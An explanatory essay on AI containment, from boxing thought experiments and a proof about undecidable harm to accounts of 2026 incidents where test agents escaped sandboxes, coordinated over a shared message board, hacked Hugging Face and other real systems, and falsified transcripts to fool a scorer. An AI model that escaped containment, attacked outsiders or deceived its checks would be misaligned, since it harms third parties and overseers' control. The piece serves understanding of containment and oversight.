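In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could study and use their output safely. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers examined a stricter version, in which researchers would create AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He called this ideal the leakproof singularity. "Singularity" refers to a runaway process in which AI systems design ever more intelligent successors.

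Chalmers concluded that the ideal was unattainable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them, and at the very least they must observe it.
2. Observing it lets information out of the simulated world, and that information affects the observers.
3. So any system worth having leaks.
4. People decide whether the system gets more access to the outside world.
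5. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out which outputs would lead people to grant that access.
6. So if people observe a superintelligence that aims to get out, it almost certainly will.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they establish little. Reactor buildings also leak, but usually too little to hurt anyone. The argument depends mostly on step 5, which predicts the abilities of a machine that nobody has observed. More intelligence does not help in every contest. A superintelligence would beat anyone at chess, but it could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play always forces a draw. Nobody knows whether persuading a forewarned committee is more like chess or noughts and crosses.

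Step 5 also depends on what the system knows about people. Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in by not conversing with the system, giving it no access to human texts, and leaving as few clues as possible in the design of its world. This safeguard was lost before it was needed, because developers now train language models on enormous quantities of human writing and sell them as conversation partners.

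Chalmers still recommended starting in virtual worlds, where early systems would be less able to get out and people could watch them for a while. Researchers could then open the barriers in stages if the systems turned out well, or leave them in isolation or slow the simulation down if they turned out badly. Chalmers thought that switching the simulation off might be unacceptable, since that would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious.

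### Machines that only answer questions

An oracle AI is a boxed system that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong's later paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), makes the stronger claim that oracles are "strictly safer than general AIs", and notes that developers can add many further precautions.

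Armstrong lists three ways an oracle could still do harm: people might fall into a trap, give in to social engineering (manipulation of the people who run a system), or become dependent on its answers. Dependence could develop even if the oracle had no hostile aim. A finance ministry that had followed an oracle's advice for ten years with good results would find it hard to stop, and its own economists might no longer be able to check the advice.

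A system with fewer ways to act is safer if people treat it as they would an unrestricted one, but they might not. Developers who trust the box may build a more capable system than they would otherwise dare to, or ask it about matters on which they would never let an unrestricted AI act.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took up Chalmers's problem in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011). He proposed a protocol for a more secure box, which might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. He also suggested limiting the system to yes-or-no answers, according to *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021).

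Some arithmetic shows what such a limit would cost. A series of *n* yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^*n* possibilities, and

2^30 ≈ 1.07 billion

so thirty answers are enough to pick one promising molecule from a list of a billion. That would be a valuable service through a very narrow channel, but it works only if somebody already has the list. To get the design of a machine that nobody had thought of, people would need many thousands of answers, and together those answers could carry as much as pages of text. A narrow channel also does nothing to make a single answer true. If doctors ask whether a drug is safe, one wrong "yes" could kill a great many patients.

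The conflict between keeping an AI tightly boxed and making it useful is mildest where people can check an answer without trusting its source. Mathematical proofs are the best case, because a small, well-understood program can check a proof written in a formal language. Nobody has a comparable way to check advice on running an economy, and people would be most tempted to rely on a superintelligence for such questions.

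Yampolskiy argued that people should never let an AI out of its box. But in *The AI containment problem*, he also thinks it unlikely that anyone can confine an AI securely for long, and hopes only to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. Such a box therefore makes sense only as a temporary measure.

### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began using a role-playing game to test some people's confidence that a gatekeeper could simply refuse to let the AI out. He claimed that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", where a transhuman is a mind beyond the human level.

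One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text. The gatekeeper must take part in the conversation for an agreed minimum time, which was two hours in Yudkowsky's games. The AI player may not offer real-world inducements, such as money. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words does not count.

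An online history, *AI-Box Experiment*, records that Yudkowsky won his first two games and one of the next three, then stopped in 2005. Both losses came in games with real money at stake. Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes another 26 games by Justin Corwin, who set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's had volunteered. Corwin also won many games but not all. Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts, so nobody else can judge why the gatekeepers gave in, or whether they would have with more at stake.

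Three wins in five games are weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would fail. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, the 95% confidence interval for the AI player's chance of winning would run from about 15% to 95%, and in fact each had chosen to play. Yampolskiy, who is not optimistic about boxing either, criticised the protocol as unscientific and designed to show that confinement is impossible.

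A single honest win in these games refutes the claim that no argument could ever persuade a gatekeeper, and a superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky. The games are much weaker evidence against boxing in general, because a gatekeeper in a game loses little by giving in, while a real one would have strong reasons both to refuse and to agree. A real laboratory could also require several people to approve a release, although that would help less if the same argument persuaded all of them. One of the gatekeepers who let the AI out continued to support boxing where it made sense.

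Network connections may be a weaker part of the box than text conversation. In several tests in 2026, models used them to reach outside systems without having to persuade a gatekeeper.

### A proof about harmful programs

Games and thought experiments do not show whether a better box might work. Alfonseca and colleagues tried to settle the question mathematically. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever.

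In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that reads the text of any program, uses the method to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, this new program would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction.

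Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a general test for harmful programs would solve the halting problem. Let Harm(R, D) be a test that always finishes, and always correctly reports whether running program R on input D would harm people. The proof goes like this:

1. Assume that Harm works for every program and every input.
2. Choose any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so running it harms nobody.
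3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, carries out some harmful act.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it does not.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

The paper defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. It assumes that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Controlling such a machine would require the impossible test, so the paper concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

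The Max Planck Society announced the result in a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a much stronger claim than the theorem proves.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof is correct, but it rules out less than its title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, points out that the central idea goes back to the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 and applies to every kind of software. By the same reasoning, no general test can tell whether an arbitrary program checks passwords correctly, yet people use password checkers every day.

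Developers need a test that works for the particular program they have built, not for arbitrary programs. CSER draws a comparison with geometry, where mathematicians can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have formally verified some complicated programs, including an operating system, partly by writing them to be easier to check.

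An undecidable problem can still be solved for a limited set of cases, as an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues has since shown. They discuss busy beavers, which are simple abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them. When the paper came out, the case of machines with five internal states was still open because mathematicians had been unable to analyze about forty of these machines. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for every machine of that size with a computer-checked proof.

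Alfonseca and colleagues expected this objection, so they assumed that a superintelligence could run any program at all. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even a very capable one would have no need to. Developers have instead built AI agents that routinely write and run new code, so the assumption describes today's agents fairly well. Their operators can still limit how long the code runs and what it can reach. In the paper's formal setting, one could find out whether a program will do harm within the next hour by running an isolated copy for an hour, although this would not show whether it will ever do harm. In practice, nobody can give the copy the same surroundings as the original, and a capable AI might behave differently if it could tell that it was the copy.

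The theorem rules out a test that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one, but it also leaves room for tests that err only on the side of caution. A cautious test could approve a program only when it had a proof that the program was safe, and reject everything else. It would never approve a harmful program, provided its definition of harm was right, but it would reject many safe ones. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice the best case is a small but positive error rate. With a cautious test, all of those errors could be false alarms, which would reduce usefulness. Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is safe, so a cautious test might reject everything of interest.

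Most importantly for boxing, the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues concerns predicting harm. It shows that no algorithm can always decide correctly when to let an arbitrary program act on the world. It does not show that barriers leak, and it in fact assumes a perfect barrier, since step 2 relies on T running in isolation. Lampson also wanted to confine an arbitrary program, and he could hope to succeed because his solution did not require any prediction. The confined program might stop working, but it would not leak. A box that lets nothing out never has to decide when to let a program act, but it is open to Chalmers's objection that such a box is useless.

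*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a helpful distinction from Yudkowsky. People sometimes call a thing impossible because they have a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and sometimes because they cannot see any way to do it. A perfect general test for harm is impossible in the first sense, but keeping a superintelligence in a box while using its answers is at most impossible in the second.

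### Testing in a box that might fail

Someone who accepts that a box will eventually fail can still want one for the early stages. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) assumes that nobody knows what motives or abilities a future AGI will have. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with at least human-level ability across most tasks. A prudent team would test such a system before using it, but the tests could be dangerous, so the team needs a secure place to run them. The box also has to stop the system from tampering with its test environment, which could spoil the results. Tighter containment costs more, and the paper recommends defence in depth.

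An invented example shows how much an imperfect box might help. Suppose that one new AI model in ten is dangerous. If its developer releases every model untested, the risk from each is 10%. Now suppose that the developer tests each model in a box first. A dangerous model escapes from the box 5% of the time, and if it stays inside, the tests detect the danger 80% of the time. The risk falls to

0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.024

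or 2.4%. The box is far from perfect, but it removes about three quarters of the risk.

That benefit shrinks as models become more capable. If a dangerous model escapes half the time, and can hide its intentions so well that the tests catch only one in five of those that stay inside, the risk is

0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.09

or 9%, hardly better than no box at all. Confidence in the box could also make matters worse. With the original, effective box, a developer who felt safe enough to build models of which half were dangerous would face a risk of 12%, more than the 10% it started with.

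The case for testing therefore depends on how capable the system is and on what developers do with the time they gain. Chalmers and Yampolskiy both thought that confinement would work better with early systems, or at least work for a while. Developers benefit from that period if they use it to learn how their models behave, but if they use it only to build the next model, they end up with a more capable system under the same containment.

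### Boxing as one safeguard among several

Bostrom divides methods for controlling a superintelligence into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by boxing it, running it on weaker hardware, or setting tripwires that shut it down if it does something alarming. Motivation selection tries to give the system aims that make it safe. Many researchers want both. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose two lines of defence against misaligned AI. Training and oversight should align the model, and monitoring and access controls should limit the harm if it is misaligned anyway.

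Defence in depth requires safeguards with different weaknesses, as alignment and containment have. An aligned system would not try to escape even if its box were badly built, and a good box might hold a system that training had failed to align.

But the safeguards may share more weaknesses than they appear to. If a company uses one AI model to monitor another and trained both in the same way, a single flaw in the training could affect both. A system could also deceive its developers into believing it is aligned, which would defeat the first safeguard and might lead them to relax the second because they no longer see a need for it.

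Yampolskiy doubts that layers are enough, arguing that capability control is at best temporary and that people can hope only for "Safer AI", never for completely safe AI. Yampolskiy also argues that where human survival is concerned "there is no such thing as partial safety". This claim is too strong when applied to a single decision, since a 1% chance of catastrophe is much better than a 10% chance. It is more persuasive over the long run, because small yearly risks add up. Layers would have to keep improving for as long as the systems existed, a perpetual duty that Microsoft AI described in 2025.

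### The case for not building superintelligence

Yudkowsky no longer spends time on whether a gatekeeper would refuse to let an AI out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Engineers train a modern AI's huge network until it performs well rather than writing its aims line by line, and they cannot reliably predict what aims it will end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence whose aims differ from ours to take the resources it needs, and to be capable enough to kill everyone in the process.

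They also do not expect engineers to learn from failure in the usual way, because developers can experiment safely only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. The methods developers learn from those systems must then work the first time on one that is strong enough, since nobody would be left to correct a mistake. This applies to boxes as much as to training, because a box that has held a hundred weaker systems still has not been tested on one that could overpower humanity.

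Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop work towards superintelligence. It would put collections of advanced AI chips above a certain size under international monitoring, and the threshold could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published a short statement calling for a less absolute ban, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Like the mirror-life group's demand for compelling evidence, the statement does not specify what evidence would be enough. Some of it would presumably have to come from tests on weaker systems in boxes, so containment research would still be useful under such a ban.

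Critics dispute the claim that there will be only one chance. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objects that the argument assumes a sudden leap in AI capability, an assumption the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, each generation may be similar enough to the last for lessons to carry over, and some failures may be serious without being fatal. But if a system quickly goes from harmless to overwhelming, a long record of successful containment gives little assurance that containment will hold. Whether progress will be gradual or sudden is probably the most important disagreement between those who would rely on boxes for a time and those who would not build superintelligent AI at all.

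Bostrom raises a different objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Everyone now alive will die without large advances in medicine, and superintelligence might provide them. Bostrom finds that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting if only the interests of existing people count. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. People who give weight to future generations have reason to wait longer, since extinction would harm those generations far more than a delay would.

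A pause at that point would also put heavy demands on containment, because the system would already exist, its developers would be trying to make it safe, and rivals might be close behind. Yudkowsky and Soares, like the mirror-life group, propose stopping earlier, while the hazard is still hypothetical. Their task is harder than that group's because several of the world's richest companies are competing to build more capable AI.

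## The OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face in July 2026

By 2026, developers were testing capable models in real versions of the boxes that were mostly hypothetical in these arguments. In July of that year, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps.

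OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of the test's 898 tasks gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep programs from reaching other systems. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through a shared internal service that had outside access, and they got out through that service.

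OpenAI also ran the test without the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability. That is a reasonable way to measure a hazard, but it meant that containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

### When OpenAI noticed

The first signs came two months before the intrusion. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed both kinds of activity around that time.

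On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

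The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its co-founder Clément Delangue later said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.

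OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked another company. By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since staff first saw agents online without permission. Its monitoring was better than this delay suggests. The observation in May, the alert in June and the crash in July each gave someone a chance to stop the tests. But the managers who handled the July incident did not know about the agents' message board, or did not understand its significance. Much the same had happened at Pirbright, where senior managers did not know what their inspector knew about the drains.

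### The damage

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noted that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they ran it only as a simulation. The damage stayed small partly because of how the agents behaved after they escaped, which OpenAI could not have counted on.

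Safeguards on other models also hampered the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

### Release and cross-contamination

At OpenAI, the barrier between the agents and the internet failed (a release), and so did the barrier between test runs (cross-contamination). Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task, but agents used the shared service to leave messages, divide up work and pass on what they had found.

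Sharing made the release much larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 agents run separately and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86

and on average two get out. If the agents can share what they find, one discovery may be enough to let out every agent that reads about it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model. The rest ran GPT-5.6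 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

Both barriers depended on the same service, so both could fail from the same cause. OpenAI's repair in early July dealt mainly with one of them. Staff blocked the known route agents had used to take control of the service, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the agents' messages. But the people in charge had not recognised the message board as a separate problem, and agents set up a new one on 8 July.

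Rebuilding the service also could not remove what the research model had already learned. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could reach the internet and one another, and the training sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the model's training runs. The earlier leaks had in effect given the model practice, so it was harder to contain in July than in May.

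### Tasks that no model had solved

None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, so many of these tasks were probably impossible. If so, models had found correct answers to some impossible tasks by other means. OpenAI's scoring would not have revealed this because it checked only the flag.

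An agent with an impossible task has no legitimate way to finish, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. Some had far larger computing budgets than OpenAI's customers can use, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. Very hard tasks help a developer find the limits of a model's ability, but impossible ones reveal little about them. In this case, the impossible tasks led agents to spend days looking for weaknesses in the barrier.

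OpenAI first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR found that they had done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

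OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the intrusion did not improve their scores. A developer might have correctly judged beforehand that an agent had nothing to gain by leaving the sandbox, but would have been wrong to infer that the risk was low.

### The outside investigation

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task, but joined the attack anyway. OpenAI's own review found that some agents refused and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

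The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer. The falsified passages were small tests and easy to spot, but they are still worrying because investigators need accurate records to reconstruct a release, and a more successful falsification might leave no trace.

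The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR acknowledges that the agents made mistakes and that it cannot rule out deliberate deception.

OpenAI also limited the investigation. The agreed scope excluded the quality of the safeguards, the full extent of the breach and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it made some drafting decisions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that nobody should call such a report independent.

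That criticism is too strong, since METR contradicted OpenAI's account of the agents' motive and was open about its own limits. But its investigation was much narrower than Anderson's inquiry into Pirbright, which examined what managers and regulators had known. METR could not similarly examine why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to look for the underlying causes of such incidents.

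### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI stopped using the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. For future tests of risky code, OpenAI promised stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, so that an agent could not escape through a single compromised service. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach, and plans to test the barriers regularly with its own models.

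OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It found that its models were much less likely to attack systems outside their task, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, when it gave them the instructions and software used in its products. Even so, a hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent started the main message board.

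OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in tests like this one. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. The June alert also shows that a warning does not help if staff let the test continue. A new rule for the most severe alerts may be the more important change. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

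*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, another LessWrong post, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly mundane. Much of it was, including the shared service, the impossible tasks and the warnings that did not reach the right people. Better engineering and management can fix those, but it is less clear that they can fix a model's tendency to look for ways around any barrier it meets.

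### Was the environment ever sealed?

Experts disagreed about how much the incident showed about containment in general. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, calling sandboxes "notoriously insecure". She said the environment was never truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit systems for nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical computers from the internet.

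Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. He was more worried about the models, and asked what to expect from much more powerful ones if developers cannot contain a model at this level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, supported stronger containment but thought people should also prepare for a world in which "even best practices aren't really good enough".

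Khlaaf is right about this test. A physical gap would probably have kept the agents off the internet, and OpenAI could have copied the necessary software into the environment beforehand. The incident is therefore weak evidence that well-built containment would fail. But a physical gap would not have separated the runs from each other if the agents still shared a service inside it.

Hobbhahn's question remains even if OpenAI's barrier was poor. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents got past it by finding previously unknown weaknesses. The earlier tests could not show how well the barrier would hold against more capable models. An OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that nobody could patch everything "a creative AI can do". The incident cannot confirm Wildeford's doubt, because OpenAI was not following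 the best available practice, but it does give developers a reason to limit the damage a model could do if it got out.

### The laws that did not require disclosure

After the attack, Delangue asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including releasing details for others to study, and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a detailed report, though American state law apparently did not require it to disclose the incident.

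California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". Booth puts the threshold at a risk of death or serious injury to over 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property losses. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, said the bar was so high that companies would report only "the most grievous incidents".

The definitions are somewhat more complicated than that. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

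- unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which is where the threshold Booth describes comes in
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face incident, so loss of control alone did not make it reportable. The rule on deception might have applied, since agents had falsified records. But they did so mainly to fool a scorer, and a regulator would also have had to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

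New York's law could not have applied because, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor and legislators agreed to rewrite the law largely to match California's wording. The amended text from the New York State Senate likewise counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

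Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said the version the legislature originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change and wrote that "the law shouldn't give them a choice". The earlier definition included incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025). Bores's reading is plausible, since agents that escape a test and break into another company are fairly good evidence of such a risk. A lower threshold would also produce more reports of harmless events, but those can be useful, like Canada's records of laboratory exposures.

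A duty to disclose would have changed little after 20 July, because OpenAI went public the day after it linked its agents to the attack. It could have mattered more on 5 July, if the law had covered agents that took control of an internal service without hurting anyone. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the intrusion began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

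## AI tests connected to the internet by mistake or by design

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandbox, but Anthropic's models already had internet access because a configuration error had left their test environments connected.

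### Four incidents at Anthropic

An outside partner had built all the tests, which Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The instructions wrongly told the model that it had no internet access and did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without their usual filters against hacking.

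| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped on realising that they were real |
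| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the task |

Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time for someone to intervene. Anthropic found the incidents only afterwards, by searching its transcripts.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents but missed a set of tests that had also been online. It discovered that set in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the group that had investigated OpenAI's agents, and found a fourth incident in it. That incident had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

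Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are not much of a test. A search that missed a third of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in five:

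(2/3)^4 ≈ 0.20

The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may have shared some blind spots with the models it was checking.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning, and the company concluded that they attacked real targets because they thought these were part of the exercise. Anthropic made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, describing the hacking as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a critic's complaint relayed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

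By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. The first was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing the task. The second was recklessness, a tendency to continue even when this could do harm.

Much of the evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the transcript, change some of the information it sees and check whether it acts differently. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. Those signs should have stopped it if it had attacked only because it thought it was in a simulation. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

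Mythos 5's reasoning during the real incident supports the same conclusion. Several times, when it encountered a sign that it was online, the model wrote that it could continue because its next step would work whether or not it was online. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the task history, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

The other models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but this may have been luck,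 because it continued the attack in most resampled runs.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause in its training. It says that all four incidents involved one model pursuing its assigned task, without trying to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. It therefore regards them as severe cases of faults it already knew about. Its checks before release had not shown that the faults were this severe.

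Researchers cannot directly observe what a model believes, and Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity gave only weak evidence of its beliefs. The model's behavior when it saw different evidence about whether its environment was real is more useful for containment. A developer could not have relied on clearer signs that the environment was real to stop Mythos 5, although better instructions might have stopped Opus 4.7.

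### Replaying the incidents in a simulation

Anthropic next built simulated versions of the incidents to see how other models would behave. One was a misconfigured exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. At a 30% rate, the chance of at least one such action in seven runs is about 92%.

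These rates may not carry over to the real internet. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, and they might have held back in a real one. But Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so such statements are not reliable.

This problem is hard to avoid because nobody can responsibly repeat the test with real victims. Researchers can make a simulation more realistic, but a capable model may still recognise it. A low rate of harmful actions could understate the risk, because a model may behave well when it suspects that someone is testing its alignment.

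### A British test with the internet switched on

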